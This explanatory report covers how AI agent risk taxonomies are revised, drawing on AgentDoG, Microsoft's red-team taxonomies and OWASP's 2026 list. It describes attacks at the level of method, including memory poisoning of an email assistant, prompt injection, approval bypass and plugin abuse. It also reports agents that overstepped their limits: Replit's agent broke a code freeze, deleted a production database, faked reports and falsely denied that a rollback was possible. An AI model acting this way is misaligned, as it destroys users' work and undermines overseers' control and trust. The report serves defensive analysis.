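# Revising AI agent risk taxonomies from incidents, red-team findings and deployment reports

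## What a risk taxonomy is for and how a failure can change it

A risk taxonomy for AI agents is a set of named categories of failure or harm, usually arranged in a hierarchy. Developers use its lowest categories, the leaves, to write safety tests for an agent and examples to train it on. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that perceives inputs from its environment, reasons over them with some autonomy, and takes actions toward goals that a user has specified. The actions matter most here because an agent with access to a mailbox, a payment card or a company's servers can mistakenly send messages, buy things or delete files, whereas a chatbot's mistake leaves wrong text on a screen. The same model can also fail differently on two platforms, because whoever deploys it decides what it may access and how often a person checks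 its work.

People keep giving agents new tools, and the agents keep failing in ways that existing taxonomies don't cover. Maintainers therefore need to revise their taxonomies, and they need a way to decide whether a new failure calls for a new category or is a known type of failure in a new setting.

### From a leaf to a training example

*AgentDoG*, a 2026 project of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, shows how a category becomes data. The project produced a guard model, which reads the record of an agent's work and judges whether the agent behaved safely. Its taxonomy has three dimensions: where a risk comes from (8 categories), how the agent goes wrong (14) and what harm follows (10). To make one example, the project's software draws a category from each dimension, such as a corrupted tool output, a failure to check that output, and financial harm. A planning model then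 turns the three categories into a scenario with a task, a setting and a possible hazard. For instance, an agent that pays invoices might look up a supplier's bank details and receive a forged account number.

Other models then act out the scenario and produce a trajectory, or trace, which is the ordered record of the agent's actions and the response to each one. The plan fixes the outcome in advance. In the safe version the agent notices the forged number and stops, and in the unsafe version it pays. A trajectory counts as unsafe if any step in it is unsafe, even if the final message looks harmless. The labeled trajectory then goes into the training set or into a test set that the developers keep separate.

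This procedure gives even rare categories their share of examples. However, the software is unlikely to produce a failure deliberately if the taxonomy has no category for it to draw. Such a failure could still appear by accident, but the quality check would probably discard it, because it removes trajectories whose content does not match the categories drawn. The taxonomy has a broad leaf for an agent's internal failures, which fits almost any failure without an outside cause. But that leaf covers hallucination, bad reasoning, wrong tool choice and misreading of the task, so drawing it does little to steer the planner towards any one of them.

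*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of this kind in an existing test suite. It compared its catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed agent events with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for prompt injection, in which text placed in an agent's input redirects it away from its instructions. The tests fall on three of the registry's twelve attack surfaces, and every test involves an attacker. The registry, however, contains 92 safety failures with no attacker. This is hardly a fault in InjecAgent, which was built to test injection, but a developer who relied on it alone would miss all 92 failures.

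### Starting from theory or from cases

A top-down category comes from theory, threat modelling or policy, before anyone has recorded a matching failure. People add a bottom-up category when recorded failures do not fit the existing ones. Top-down categories can cover disasters that have not happened yet, but those disasters may never happen. Bottom-up categories are based on real events, but only those that someone noticed and wrote down.

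Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, set out a procedure that alternates between the two. They had surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies and judged that 24 had used intuition, with no explicit method. They define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two characteristics. Every object must have exactly one characteristic in each dimension, so the characteristics within a dimension can't overlap and must cover every object.

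The designer first chooses a "meta-characteristic", the general feature from which all the others must follow, based on the taxonomy's purpose. For example, someone sorting computers by processing power will look at processors and memory, while someone sorting them by how people use them will look at the interface. For a taxonomy meant to generate safety tests, a sensible choice is whatever would change the test.

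Next the designer sets the conditions for stopping and then works in rounds. The designer can start a round with a batch of cases, look for features that only some of them share, and group these features into dimensions. Or the designer can think up dimensions first and then look for cases that fit them. After each round the designer checks the stopping conditions and, if they are not met, chooses either approach for the next. Nickerson and colleagues tried this on mobile applications. In the first round they looked at voice calls, messaging and mobile television, and identified two dimensions, whether the user interacts in real time and whether information flows in one direction or both. Because that round had added dimensions, they needed another.

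They list eight objective conditions for stopping:

- The designer has examined all the objects, or a representative sample.
- The last round merged or split no objects.
- It added no dimension or characteristic.
- It merged or split no dimension or characteristic.
- Every characteristic has at least one object under it.
- No dimension repeats another.
- No characteristic repeats another within its dimension.
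- No combination of characteristics appears twice.

The taxonomy should also meet five subjective conditions: it should be concise, robust (it distinguishes the objects well enough to be of interest), comprehensive, extendible and explanatory.

Some of this transfers badly to agent failures. Nobody has a representative sample of them, so a taxonomy may stop changing only because its designers have exhausted the kinds of cases they can get. The rule against empty categories is worse, since it would remove a category for a catastrophe that has not yet occurred. Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021) revisited the method eight years later in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*. A reasonable exception is to keep an empty category that came from theory, if the designers state that it is empty. The ban on overlap is also hard to keep. Wang and colleagues let their coders assign several categories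 to one incident, because one incident often contains several breakdowns.

### Seven responses to a new failure

When a report of a new failure arrives, the maintainers of a taxonomy can leave the list alone or change it in one of six ways. To choose, they can ask whether the failure differs from earlier ones in its cause, in the control that would have prevented or contained it, or only in its setting. A control might be a permission, an approval step or a backup. The setting is the product, the industry or the kind of data involved. In the table below, the examples for splitting and merging come from Wang and colleagues' work, and the others are invented.

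| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| File under an existing leaf | Only the setting is new | An agent deletes a photo folder instead of a customer table |
| Broaden a leaf | The case falls just outside the wording, but the same control stops it | "Instructions hidden in web pages" becomes "instructions hidden in retrieved content" |
| Add a leaf | Cause and control are both new | A list made up of attacks gains "destructive action with no attacker" |
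| Split a leaf | Its cases need different controls | Wang and colleagues separated failures that users had no time to stop from failures in which the attempt to stop the agent did not work |
| Merge two leaves | Both describe one breakdown | They folded cases where users could not tell what an agent could reach into "boundary violation" |
| Rename a leaf | The cases stay, but the name misleads | "Agent panic" becomes "destructive action after unexpected input" |
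| Retire a leaf | No case remains and none is likely | A leaf for a tool that no product offers any more |

The difference in control should usually weigh most of the three, because a safety test checks whether a control works. If the same approval step would have stopped two failures, the tests written from them will be much alike, and adding a separate leaf for the second lengthens the list without improving the tests. Wang and colleagues followed a similar rule. They split a category when its incidents differed in what the user could have done, and merged categories that turned out to describe the same breakdown from different positions. They needed more than sixteen rounds to reach stable definitions.

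People can still disagree about the test's result, because public reports often do not establish the cause and several controls might each have prevented the same failure. A change of setting can also matter, since the same mistake does more harm in a hospital than in a web shop. That is a reason to write a new scenario or record the harm separately, but not necessarily to add a leaf to the taxonomy.

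### What each source records

Most of the failures come from four kinds of source. One is incident databases, which collect public reports of harm. The AI Incident Database's entry for the case described below, *Incident 1152*, contains a short description, a date, the parties allegedly responsible and harmed, links to five press reports, and software-assigned categories. This is enough to learn what happened and to whom, but often not why. Kumar and colleagues found that the general databases do not consistently require information about the agent's role, its degree of autonomy, its tools or how any safeguard performed.

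In a red-team exercise, testers provoke failures on purpose. Their reports tend to describe the attack method well, but they usually establish a capability to cause harm rather than realized harm, which is harm that a real party suffered. In June 2025, for instance, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Kumar and colleagues record this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. In their registry, 3 of the 86 research demonstrations involved realized harm, compared with 87 of the 92 safety failures without an attacker.

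Traces give the best evidence of cause because they show the order of events inside the system, but they may stop before the consequences begin. User reports are better evidence of consequences because users know what they asked for and what they lost. However, users see only the agent's messages, not the process that produced them.

### The Replit case

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to a coding agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, tried it in July 2025. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) recounts what he posted as he used it. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. On 18 July he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. The agent then deleted his production database, which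 held the live records.

Lemkin had ordered a freeze on code and actions. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, an instruction file in the project also forbade changes without his permission and told the agent to show him each proposed change first. No attacker was involved. The database appeared to be empty, and the agent ran the database command `npm run db:push` without asking. By SaaStr's published count, 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles disappeared. Replit used one database for both development and live data at the time, which Lemkin's company had not realized.

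When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July he found that the rollback worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described the feature. He ordered another freeze on 20 July, and the agent broke it within seconds.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune (2025) reported that he announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode that lets users plan with the agent without letting it change anything. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database.

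Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, though Masad confirmed the deletion itself. The agent's explanation for the deletion is the least reliable part. It said in later messages that it had "panicked" at the empty database, but a language model generated those words afterwards, under questioning, and the same agent had been wrong about the rollback. Secondary records need care too. The OECD's automatically generated *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) lists permanent data loss as a reason for calling the event an incident, but Lemkin recovered the data. Its summary also describes the agent as fabricating data to hide the deletion, but in The Register's timeline the complaints about fake data come before the deletion. Lemkin described the project as a demo app with real data in it and estimated that he lost about 100 hours of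 work.

For a taxonomy, this incident contains several failures. Separate databases would have prevented the deletion but would not have enforced the freeze, which existed only as instructions to the agent. Enforcing it takes a permission system that the agent cannot override, and SaaStr doubted that even the planning mode was one. The remedy for the false answer about the rollback is access to accurate documentation and a second source to check against. The remedy for the fake reports is tests that the agent does not run itself. Maintainers who put the whole incident under "data loss" would write scenarios for the deletion and probably forget the other failures.

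What maintainers should do after a failure depends on the taxonomy they already have. *AgentDoG*'s taxonomy has leaves for over-privileged actions, departures from a set procedure and misleading information, so its maintainers could file each part of the failure under an existing leaf and write new scenarios. A taxonomy that covers only attacks would need a new leaf.

A later deletion shows how the test applies to a case that at first seems to differ only in the product involved. Alexey Grigorev, founder of the education company DataTalks.Club, lost 2.5 years of data when Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ran destructive commands during a server migration, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026). Confining the agent to a development database would not have been a practical remedy, because migrating live servers can require access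 to production. An approval step before any destructive command might have saved the data. The agent deleted the backups too, so keeping backups where it could not reach them might also have helped. That is an argument for splitting a leaf called "deletes production data" according to whether the agent needed its access for the task.

Two more deletions in Wang and colleagues' corpus differ in the same way. An agent in the code editor Cursor erased a production database and its backups in about nine seconds, and an agent built on OpenClaw kept emptying a Gmail inbox while its user repeatedly told it to stop. A working stop command would have saved much of the inbox, but hardly anyone could have used one in time to save the database.

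## Microsoft's taxonomy after a year of red teaming

Microsoft's AI Red Team attacks the company's AI products to find their weaknesses before outsiders do. It published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025 and a revised version on 4 June 2026. Microsoft says the first version was mainly a forecast and the second draws on a year of attacks against deployed agents. Comparing the two shows how much red teaming changed the experts' original list.

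### Version 1.0

*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues) lists 27 failure modes and classifies each as security or safety, and as novel or existing. A security failure damages the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, while a safety failure typically harms users or society. Novel failure modes occur only in agents, while existing ones also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

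| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 6, including agent impersonation, in which a malicious agent takes the place of a legitimate one | 4, including the loss of an organization's own knowledge when agents do its work |
| Existing | 10, including memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants content that the agent later recalls | 7, including hallucination |

Of the taxonomy's 27 classes of failure, 17 were already known from other AI systems. The novel ones drew attention in the press, and *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025) began by counting at least ten new classes.

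Every entry in the taxonomy has a definition and a sample scenario. In one scenario, an agent is assigned to add records to a database. Storage runs low, so the agent deletes all the existing records to make room. Bryan and colleagues published this about three months before Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production database. Lemkin's case had a different cause, but the scenario shows that experts can foresee the general type of failure, even when there is no attacker.

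Microsoft's accounts of how it developed version 1.0 differ slightly. According to the announcement, the work started with the company's own red teaming. The team catalogued failures in Microsoft's agents, groups across the company vetted the list, and interviews with outside developers helped refine it. The white paper puts the interviews first and describes an analysis of both current systems and ones people expected to build. Testers provoked failures in existing agents, but they also reviewed code and threat models and read the research on future designs. In 2026 Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* called the first version "largely forward-looking".

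Red teaming contributed to the later changes, but it probably also supplied some of the 27 categories in version 1.0, with the others coming from foresight. The white paper doesn't identify which categories came from which source, and most of its scenarios are hypothetical.

The main exception is a case study of memory poisoning. The team built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o and sent it an email containing a malicious instruction, which the assistant stored in its memory. The attack succeeded if the assistant later forwarded messages about internal code to an outsider. It did so for 4 of 10 test emails, and in the other six cases it had not checked its memory before replying. When the team changed the assistant's standing instructions to encourage it to check, the success rate more than doubled, to above 80%. A developer might well make the same change to improve the assistant, so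 each rate applies to one configuration of one agent.

### Why Microsoft revised it

Microsoft gives four reasons for the revision, three of which concern changes in the technology. The first is the rapid spread of open-source agent frameworks, especially OpenClaw, which launched in January 2026. According to Microsoft, people created more than 2,100 agents with it within 48 hours. A security audit soon found 512 vulnerabilities, and in the first week more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking access keys and credentials. OpenClaw's add-on marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins, some of which posed as trading bots to steal credentials.

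The second is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which became the usual way to connect models to outside tools. In 2025 the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities gained 99 entries for MCP-related software. The third is that computer-use agents, which read a screen and operate it much as a person would, moved from research into products. Version 1.0 had no category specifically for them.

Only the fourth reason is the red team's own year of testing.

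Among the figures for OpenClaw and MCP, the malicious plugins are stronger evidence than the catalogued vulnerabilities. Somebody wrote and uploaded the plugins, while a known vulnerability may never have been exploited. The number of plugins is still a poor guide to the number of victims. This evidence is probably enough for a list that people use to write tests, because a developer can test whether an agent will install a malicious plugin before anyone has fallen victim to one.

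### The seven additions

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still cited version 1.0 in August, two months after the update. Anyone with tests written for the old list needs to know how the new categories relate to it. Microsoft explains this for only some of the new categories, so the last two columns below are based partly on a comparison of the definitions.

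| New category | What happens | Nearest category in version 1.0 | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A third-party component, such as a plugin or prompt template, carries instructions that alter the agent's behavior | Function compromise | Addition for a new route of attack |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task replace the agent's final goal | Agent compromise | Split |
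| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the agent directing the work does not verify the claim | Agent impersonation | Addition, though broadening the old category might have sufficed |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Something on the screen that looks harmless to a person redirects the agent | Cross-domain prompt injection | Addition for a new capability |
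| Session context contamination | Material from early in a session biases later steps, although no single step looks wrong | Memory poisoning | Addition |
| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the way a protocol describes tools and trusts them | Function compromise | Protocol-specific update |
| Capability and architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules | None | Addition of a known chatbot failure that matters more in agents |

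"Cross-domain prompt injection" is Microsoft's name for prompt injection through outside content, such as a web page or an email.

Session context contamination is the strongest candidate for a new leaf category in the taxonomy. It can happen within a single session, whereas memory poisoning depends on content that the agent stores and later recalls. It also needs a different control. Each step would pass an individual check, so the control has to monitor the session as a whole, and Microsoft found that most of the systems it tested could not do this.

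Capability disclosure is a more serious failure in agents than in chatbots. A chatbot that reveals its hidden instructions mostly damages the company's reputation, but an agent that does so tells an attacker which tools it has and when it asks for approval. Bryan and colleagues had excluded failures that agents inherit from their underlying models unless the agent setting added something. Disclosure meets that condition, so it could have been on the first list. The testers may have recognized its importance only when they began to rely on it. Many of their most damaging attacks required them to learn details of the system first, and they could often get those details just by asking.

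Goal hijacking is harder to separate from related categories. Microsoft split it off because "agent compromise" mixed up how an attacker gets control with what the attacker wants the agent to do. An attacker can redirect the agent's goal without taking over the whole agent. However, version 1.0 already covered this outcome in its separate list of effects, which included "agent misalignment", where the agent pursues a purpose its user or creator did not want, sometimes because of an attack. The new category treats something close to an effect as a failure mode. A web page that redirects an agent's goal now fits both prompt injection and goal hijacking, so two testers could easily classify it differently.

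Supply chain compromise and MCP abuse overlap even more. Microsoft's definition of MCP abuse explicitly includes hiding instructions in the text that tells an agent what a tool does, but this attack is also an example of a compromised third-party component. The same controls address both: verifying who published the tool, scanning its description for hidden instructions, and fixing its version so that nobody can change it unnoticed. Some problems belong only to the MCP category, such as a malicious server that overrides the behavior of a trusted one. Microsoft could have limited the category to such problems, but an engineer checking an MCP installation may prefer to find all its weaknesses in one place, even with some duplication. The category will probably need renaming if another protocol replaces MCP.

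Microsoft says that visual attacks had no meaningful precedent in version 1.0. This slightly overstates their novelty, because the old definition of cross-domain prompt injection covered any data source that an agent takes in, and a screen is a data source. A separate category still seems right, because a filter that reads text won't necessarily catch an instruction inside an image, so text-only tests would miss the problem.

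### How much of this came from red teaming

Microsoft says a year of operational data justified all seven additions. Yet its announcement reports results from red-team engagements for only two, session context contamination and capability disclosure. For visual attacks, it refers to operational experience but describes no results. The published evidence for supply chain compromise and MCP abuse consists mainly of plugins and vulnerabilities that others found.

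The remaining two failures rest on arguments. Goal hijacking draws a distinction that the old list had blurred. Inter-agent trust escalation applies an old idea from computer security, the "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its own permissions. The red team may have seen both failures many times, but readers have no results to judge that from.

Changes in the technology therefore explain at least as much of the revision as red teaming does. Someone who followed the news about OpenClaw and MCP could have proposed two or three of the seven categories without attacking an agent. But neither contamination nor disclosure looks serious on its own, so their importance is clearest to someone trying to carry out an entire attack.

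### What the year confirmed

According to Microsoft, the engagements confirmed some of version 1.0's predictions, falsified others and revealed failures that nobody on the team had anticipated. Microsoft doesn't name the falsified predictions in the announcement or mention removing any categories. If all 27 original categories remain, the list now has 34.

Red teaming confirmed some of version 1.0's predictions. The red team most consistently exploited bypass of human approval, in which an attacker gets a harmful action past the point where a person is supposed to authorize it. Version 1.0 already included this category. Bryan and colleagues had also called cross-domain prompt injection potentially the most significant failure mode for agents, and a year later Microsoft described it as the most reliable way to gain initial access to a system. Testers frequently combined it with memory poisoning,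 the subject of the 2025 case study.

Version 1.0 classed all three as existing failures. None of its six novel security failures appears among the patterns that Microsoft reports from the engagements. Bryan and colleagues expected those six mainly in systems with several agents, so the testers may have met few such systems. The attacks may also have been possible, but easier ones worked just as well. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what the team tested, and a category's absence from the reported patterns does not disprove it.

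It's also unclear what it would mean to falsify a category. Including a category in a taxonomy implies that the failure can happen. One successful attack is enough to show this, but failed attacks can't rule it out, because another attacker might succeed or another agent might be vulnerable. Red teamers could refute a narrower claim, such as that a failure is easy to provoke or usually has serious consequences. If Microsoft's testers did this, the details would be valuable to maintainers of other taxonomies, who have little evidence about which categories deserve fewer tests.

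None of the reported patterns concerns version 1.0's eleven safety failures either. Some of these failures, such as a user's unhealthy attachment to an agent or a company's gradual loss of the ability to do its own accounts, would develop over months of ordinary use. A red team attacking a product will hardly ever see them, however common they may be.

The finding about human approval changed the taxonomy document's advice on defenses. Version 1.0 advised developers to design the approval process carefully and give users enough information. Version 2.0 is much more specific. It recommends breaking a compound action into its parts before asking the user, generating the request from the actual tool calls, and requiring stronger approval for actions that are hard to undo. It also recommends using software to monitor the frequency and pattern of requests.

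These controls address different weaknesses, so the category could arguably be split, though Microsoft's announcement doesn't describe a split. It could also be worth merging the category with a neighboring safety category in version 1.0, which covers approval requests that tell the user too little. In version 1.0's example, an agent asks permission to send an email without naming the recipient. No attacker is involved, but a clearer request would help against both failures.

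The successful attacks also combined categories, which a list of categories doesn't show. They often began with disclosure that made a later step possible, and a single injection could plant a memory that affected many later sessions. A developer who writes one scenario for each lowest-level category would test these parts separately and might find each one tolerable. Microsoft therefore recommends testing complete tasks with multi-step attacks.

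### What a red team can establish

Microsoft reports its frequencies in words rather than numbers. Approval bypass occurred at "very high frequency", injection and memory poisoning at "high frequency", and contamination was "highly effective". The announcement doesn't give the number of engagements, products or attempts. Microsoft's *3 takeaways* (2025), from the same team, gave more detail, reporting more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products by October 2024.

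Without a denominator, "high frequency" could mean several things. Suppose a team tests 20 agents, only 10 of which ever ask for human approval, and bypasses approval in 9 of those 10. That is 45% of the agents tested but 90% of those that could fail in this way. If each success took 50 attempts, the rate per attempt would be about 2%. Each of these rates could be the right one for some purpose, but they would lead to different priorities.

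The number of attempts also matters, because an agent may respond differently to the same input. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programs, told CSO, a security trade publication, that one attack might work once in 100 tries while another works 90 times. Pete Bryan, the lead author of Microsoft's taxonomy, told CSO that testers must evaluate these systems repeatedly. The lack of figures in the announcement is more regrettable because the red team evidently understands the problem.

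Others do publish attack counts and success rates. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a study of 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 participants, across 30 challenges that involved language models. Automated attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. These figures let a reader compare the two methods, but they don't measure how often such attacks succeed against products in daily use. Unlike most users, the participants were trying to break the systems. Real attackers also choose their targets for money or information, so they may ignore a weakness that a tester finds interesting.

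Red teaming can show that a failure is reachable, which is reason enough to add a leaf to the taxonomy. To decide how many tests to give that leaf or which failure to fix first, a developer also needs to know how often the conditions for the failure arise in use and how much harm it causes.

Red teams can also find failures that nobody thought to list, if they are free to explore. Nageswaran's newspaper column *AI does not know what it doesn’t know* discusses one such exercise, reported in the paper "Agents of Chaos". Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of autonomous agents and succeeded 11 times. The agents disclosed medical records, wiped email servers and ran in wasteful loops for nine days. A forged governance document also let an attacker keep control of agents across sessions. The researchers had chosen red teaming to find failures that theory could not anticipate,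 and Nageswaran concludes that nobody had predicted what they found.

That conclusion is too strong as a claim about categories. Microsoft's 2025 list already had categories for resource exhaustion and memory poisoning, which fit the loops and the forged document well. It also had several that might fit the disclosures and the deletions, depending on the cause. The researchers may have been the first to see these particular chains of events, and a developer could learn a great deal from them, but most of that knowledge would be added as new scenarios under existing categories.

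Microsoft now advises red teams to make testing for its seven additions mandatory. This is sensible, but it will affect the next revision of the taxonomy. Testers who must look for goal hijacking will report more of it, even if agents are no more vulnerable to it, and they will have less time for open-ended exploration. If Microsoft published the hours spent on each category along with the number of successful attacks, readers could tell whether a rise in reports came from more testing or from more vulnerable agents.

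All seven additions concern attackers or information that would help one. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly criticizes version 1.0, describing all its security categories as adversarial. Nearly all of them are. One exception is "excessive agency", where a manager asks for advice about an employee who is performing badly and the agent dismisses the employee without consulting anyone. Version 1.0's safety categories include further failures with no attacker. The revision therefore extended the adversarial part of the list, which was already the larger part.

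In October 2026, Business Today's *'AI models cannot be trusted'* quoted Hayete Gallot, the head of Microsoft Security, who wrote that agents may behave in unintended ways and collude with other agents "without needing to be compromised". The excessive agency category could cover a single agent that oversteps its task, but none of the 27 original categories or seven additions obviously covers several agents that collude without an attacker.

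## OWASP's 2026 list: weighing incident counts against expert votes

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit foundation best known for its list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications. Since 2023 it has also published the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a similar list for software built on large language models (LLMs). Microsoft relied heavily on its own testers, whereas OWASP asks hundreds of practitioners to vote on which risks matter most. The first two editions used only those votes. For the third, published in August 2026, OWASP also counted recorded incidents, and the votes and the counts differed sharply on two of the ten risks.

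The list covers models as components of applications, and OWASP keeps a separate list for agents. Most of the ten risks apply to agents too.

### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the OWASP project behind the list, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks were purely theoretical when the project first listed them. By 2026 the project had enough recorded failures to compare with the experts' opinions. It collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Classification programs found enough detail in 6,639 of them, and the other 1,075, about 14%, were too vague to use.

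OWASP then gave the votes 75% of the weight and the incidents 25%. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* quotes the project leaders as unwilling to let "one noisy year of data" overturn practitioners' judgment. They wanted a weight large enough to move an entry by "a tier" when votes and incidents were far apart, but too small to rewrite the list. So they chose the weight for its effect on the list. It would be better to base it on how reliable the votes and the counts are, but probably nobody has measured that.

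Neither OWASP's (2026) announcement of the new edition nor Wilson's interview explains how the classifiers worked, how anyone checked them or how the project combined the two rankings. Even a 10% classifier error rate would put about 660 incidents in the wrong category, which could easily reorder the smaller categories. Two people could check the classifiers by independently categorizing a few hundred randomly chosen records, then comparing their answers with each other and with the classifiers'.

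*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset of similar size, marks each of its 7,725 incidents as curated, reviewed or automatic. With such marks, readers of OWASP's list could see whether a ranking changes when they leave out the records that nobody has reviewed. It is unclear whether OWASP's collection overlaps with this dataset.

### What a quarter of the weight can do

The following example is invented. Suppose OWASP ranked ten entries by votes and again by incidents, then averaged the two ranks with three-quarters of the weight on the votes. The lowest score comes first. Four of the entries look like this, and the other six keep their places:

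| Entry | Rank by votes | Rank by incidents | Combined score | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 5 = 5.75 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 9 = 7.50 | 8 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 8 = 8.00 | 9 |
| D | 9 | 1 | 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.00 | 7 |

Entry D has the most incidents but rises only two places. One place in the expert vote counts as much as three places in the incident ranking.

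OWASP probably did not use exactly this rule, because prompt injection would probably have lost first place. Voters ranked it first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that incidents alone would have left it outside the top ten, so its score would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11, or 3.5. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), votes and incidents fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which finished second. If it was second in both rankings, it would have scored 2.0 and taken first place.

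OWASP may have averaged points instead of ranks, which would let a big lead in the vote make up for a low incident count. Or the project leaders may have made an exception for prompt injection because they thought its count was misleading. In that case, they chose the top risk based on their explanation for the low count.

If prompt injection really fell outside the top ten by incident count, at least ten other categories had more recorded incidents. The published list has only nine other entries, so at least one of those categories is missing from it. OWASP's announcement doesn't name any missing category, but for anyone revising a taxonomy, such a category could be the most useful result of the exercise.

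### What moved

OWASP kept all ten entries and changed the order of eight. The last column follows Invicti's account of what each entry now covers.

| Entry in 2026 | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Change of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Covers instructions hidden in images, audio or video, and injections that persist in memory |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | None reported |
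| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Refers readers to the list for agents |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Includes misplaced trust in components such as downloaded models |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Includes sabotage through fine-tuning |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Emphasizes attacks that cost little to make and a lot to process |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Includes wrong outputs that trigger actions |
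| Hidden context exposure | 7 | 8 | Renamed from "system prompt leakage" and broadened |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | None |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Includes terminal commands hidden in output and links that software opens automatically |

Unbounded consumption climbed furthest because practitioners had become more worried about the cost of computing, not because of incidents. Votes and incidents both supported the rise of excessive agency, in which a system has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs. Misinformation is the clearest case of incidents moving an entry against the vote, since it ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incident count.

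Its rise of two places is relative to the 2025 list, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the incidents. To isolate that effect, OWASP would have to compare the final 2026 list with one based only on the 2026 votes.

OWASP uses "misinformation" to mean false or misleading output credible enough for a person or a program to act on. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant reports a critical vulnerability that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. In a real case, Replit's agent falsely stated that a rollback was impossible. Neither example requires an attacker. Most of the voters work in security and spend their time on attackers, which may explain why they ranked misinformation so low. Microsoft's testers also focused on attackers. Counting incidents can correct for this focus because people report accidents as well as attacks.

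The misinformation count could be too high, though. Collections of AI harms often include deepfakes and other deliberate deception, as *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* does. If OWASP's classifiers filed these under misinformation, they combined cases of people using AI to deceive with cases of applications giving wrong answers, two problems that need different controls and tests.

### Widening entries instead of adding them

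The list has ten places, so OWASP can add a category only by removing or merging another. This makes it tempting to put new attacks under existing entries, whether or not they belong there.

Broadening the entry on hidden context exposure was sensible. The old name, "system prompt leakage", referred to the developer's standing instructions to the model. The new entry also covers descriptions of the model's tools, retrieved policy documents, and anything else the model receives but the user can't see. The same control works for all of these. Developers should keep passwords and other secrets out of the material and assume that outsiders will discover it. The first version of Microsoft's taxonomy had no such entry to broaden, so Microsoft added "capability and architecture disclosure", which is nearly the same category.

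OWASP put image, audio and video attacks under prompt injection, while Microsoft created a separate category for instructions hidden in images. Microsoft's choice suits developers who are testing text filters, but OWASP mainly advises developers to assume that the model will be fooled and to limit the damage it can then do. Those limits work the same way whether the instruction arrived as text or as an image, so a single category is enough for testing them.

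A developer who writes one scenario per OWASP entry would probably test prompt injection with text and never with an image, so broad entries need a list of variants beneath them. Broadening an entry also makes its incident counts harder to compare over time. Next year's count for prompt injection could rise simply because the entry covers more.

### The defense effect

OWASP argues that the count of prompt injections is low because security teams work hard to stop them, so few successful attacks reach a public database. It calls this the "defense effect". The explanation is reasonable, and a low count that results from good defenses is a poor reason to relax them.

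A low count can have other causes, however. The number of recorded injections depends on how many attacks people attempt, what share of them succeed, and what share of the successes someone records as injections. In this invented example, three very different situations each produce ten records:

| Situation | Attempts | Share that succeed | Share of successes recorded as injection | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
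| Strong defenses | 100,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 10 |
| Few attackers interested | 200 | 50% | 10% | 10 |
| Cause rarely identified | 10,000 | 50% | 0.2% | 10 |

Some evidence suggests that defenses can't reliably stop the model from being fooled. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo said in the same article that instructions and data reach the model through one channel, so every known defense lowers an attack's chance of success without eliminating it. Microsoft's red team found that injection was the most reliable way into the systems it attacked.

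Defenses could still lower the incident count by limiting damage. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, pointed out that if a fooled agent can reach only one record, the result is a log entry instead of a breach. The injection succeeds, but nobody has much reason to report it. This explanation fits OWASP's advice better than the claim that teams are keeping injections out.

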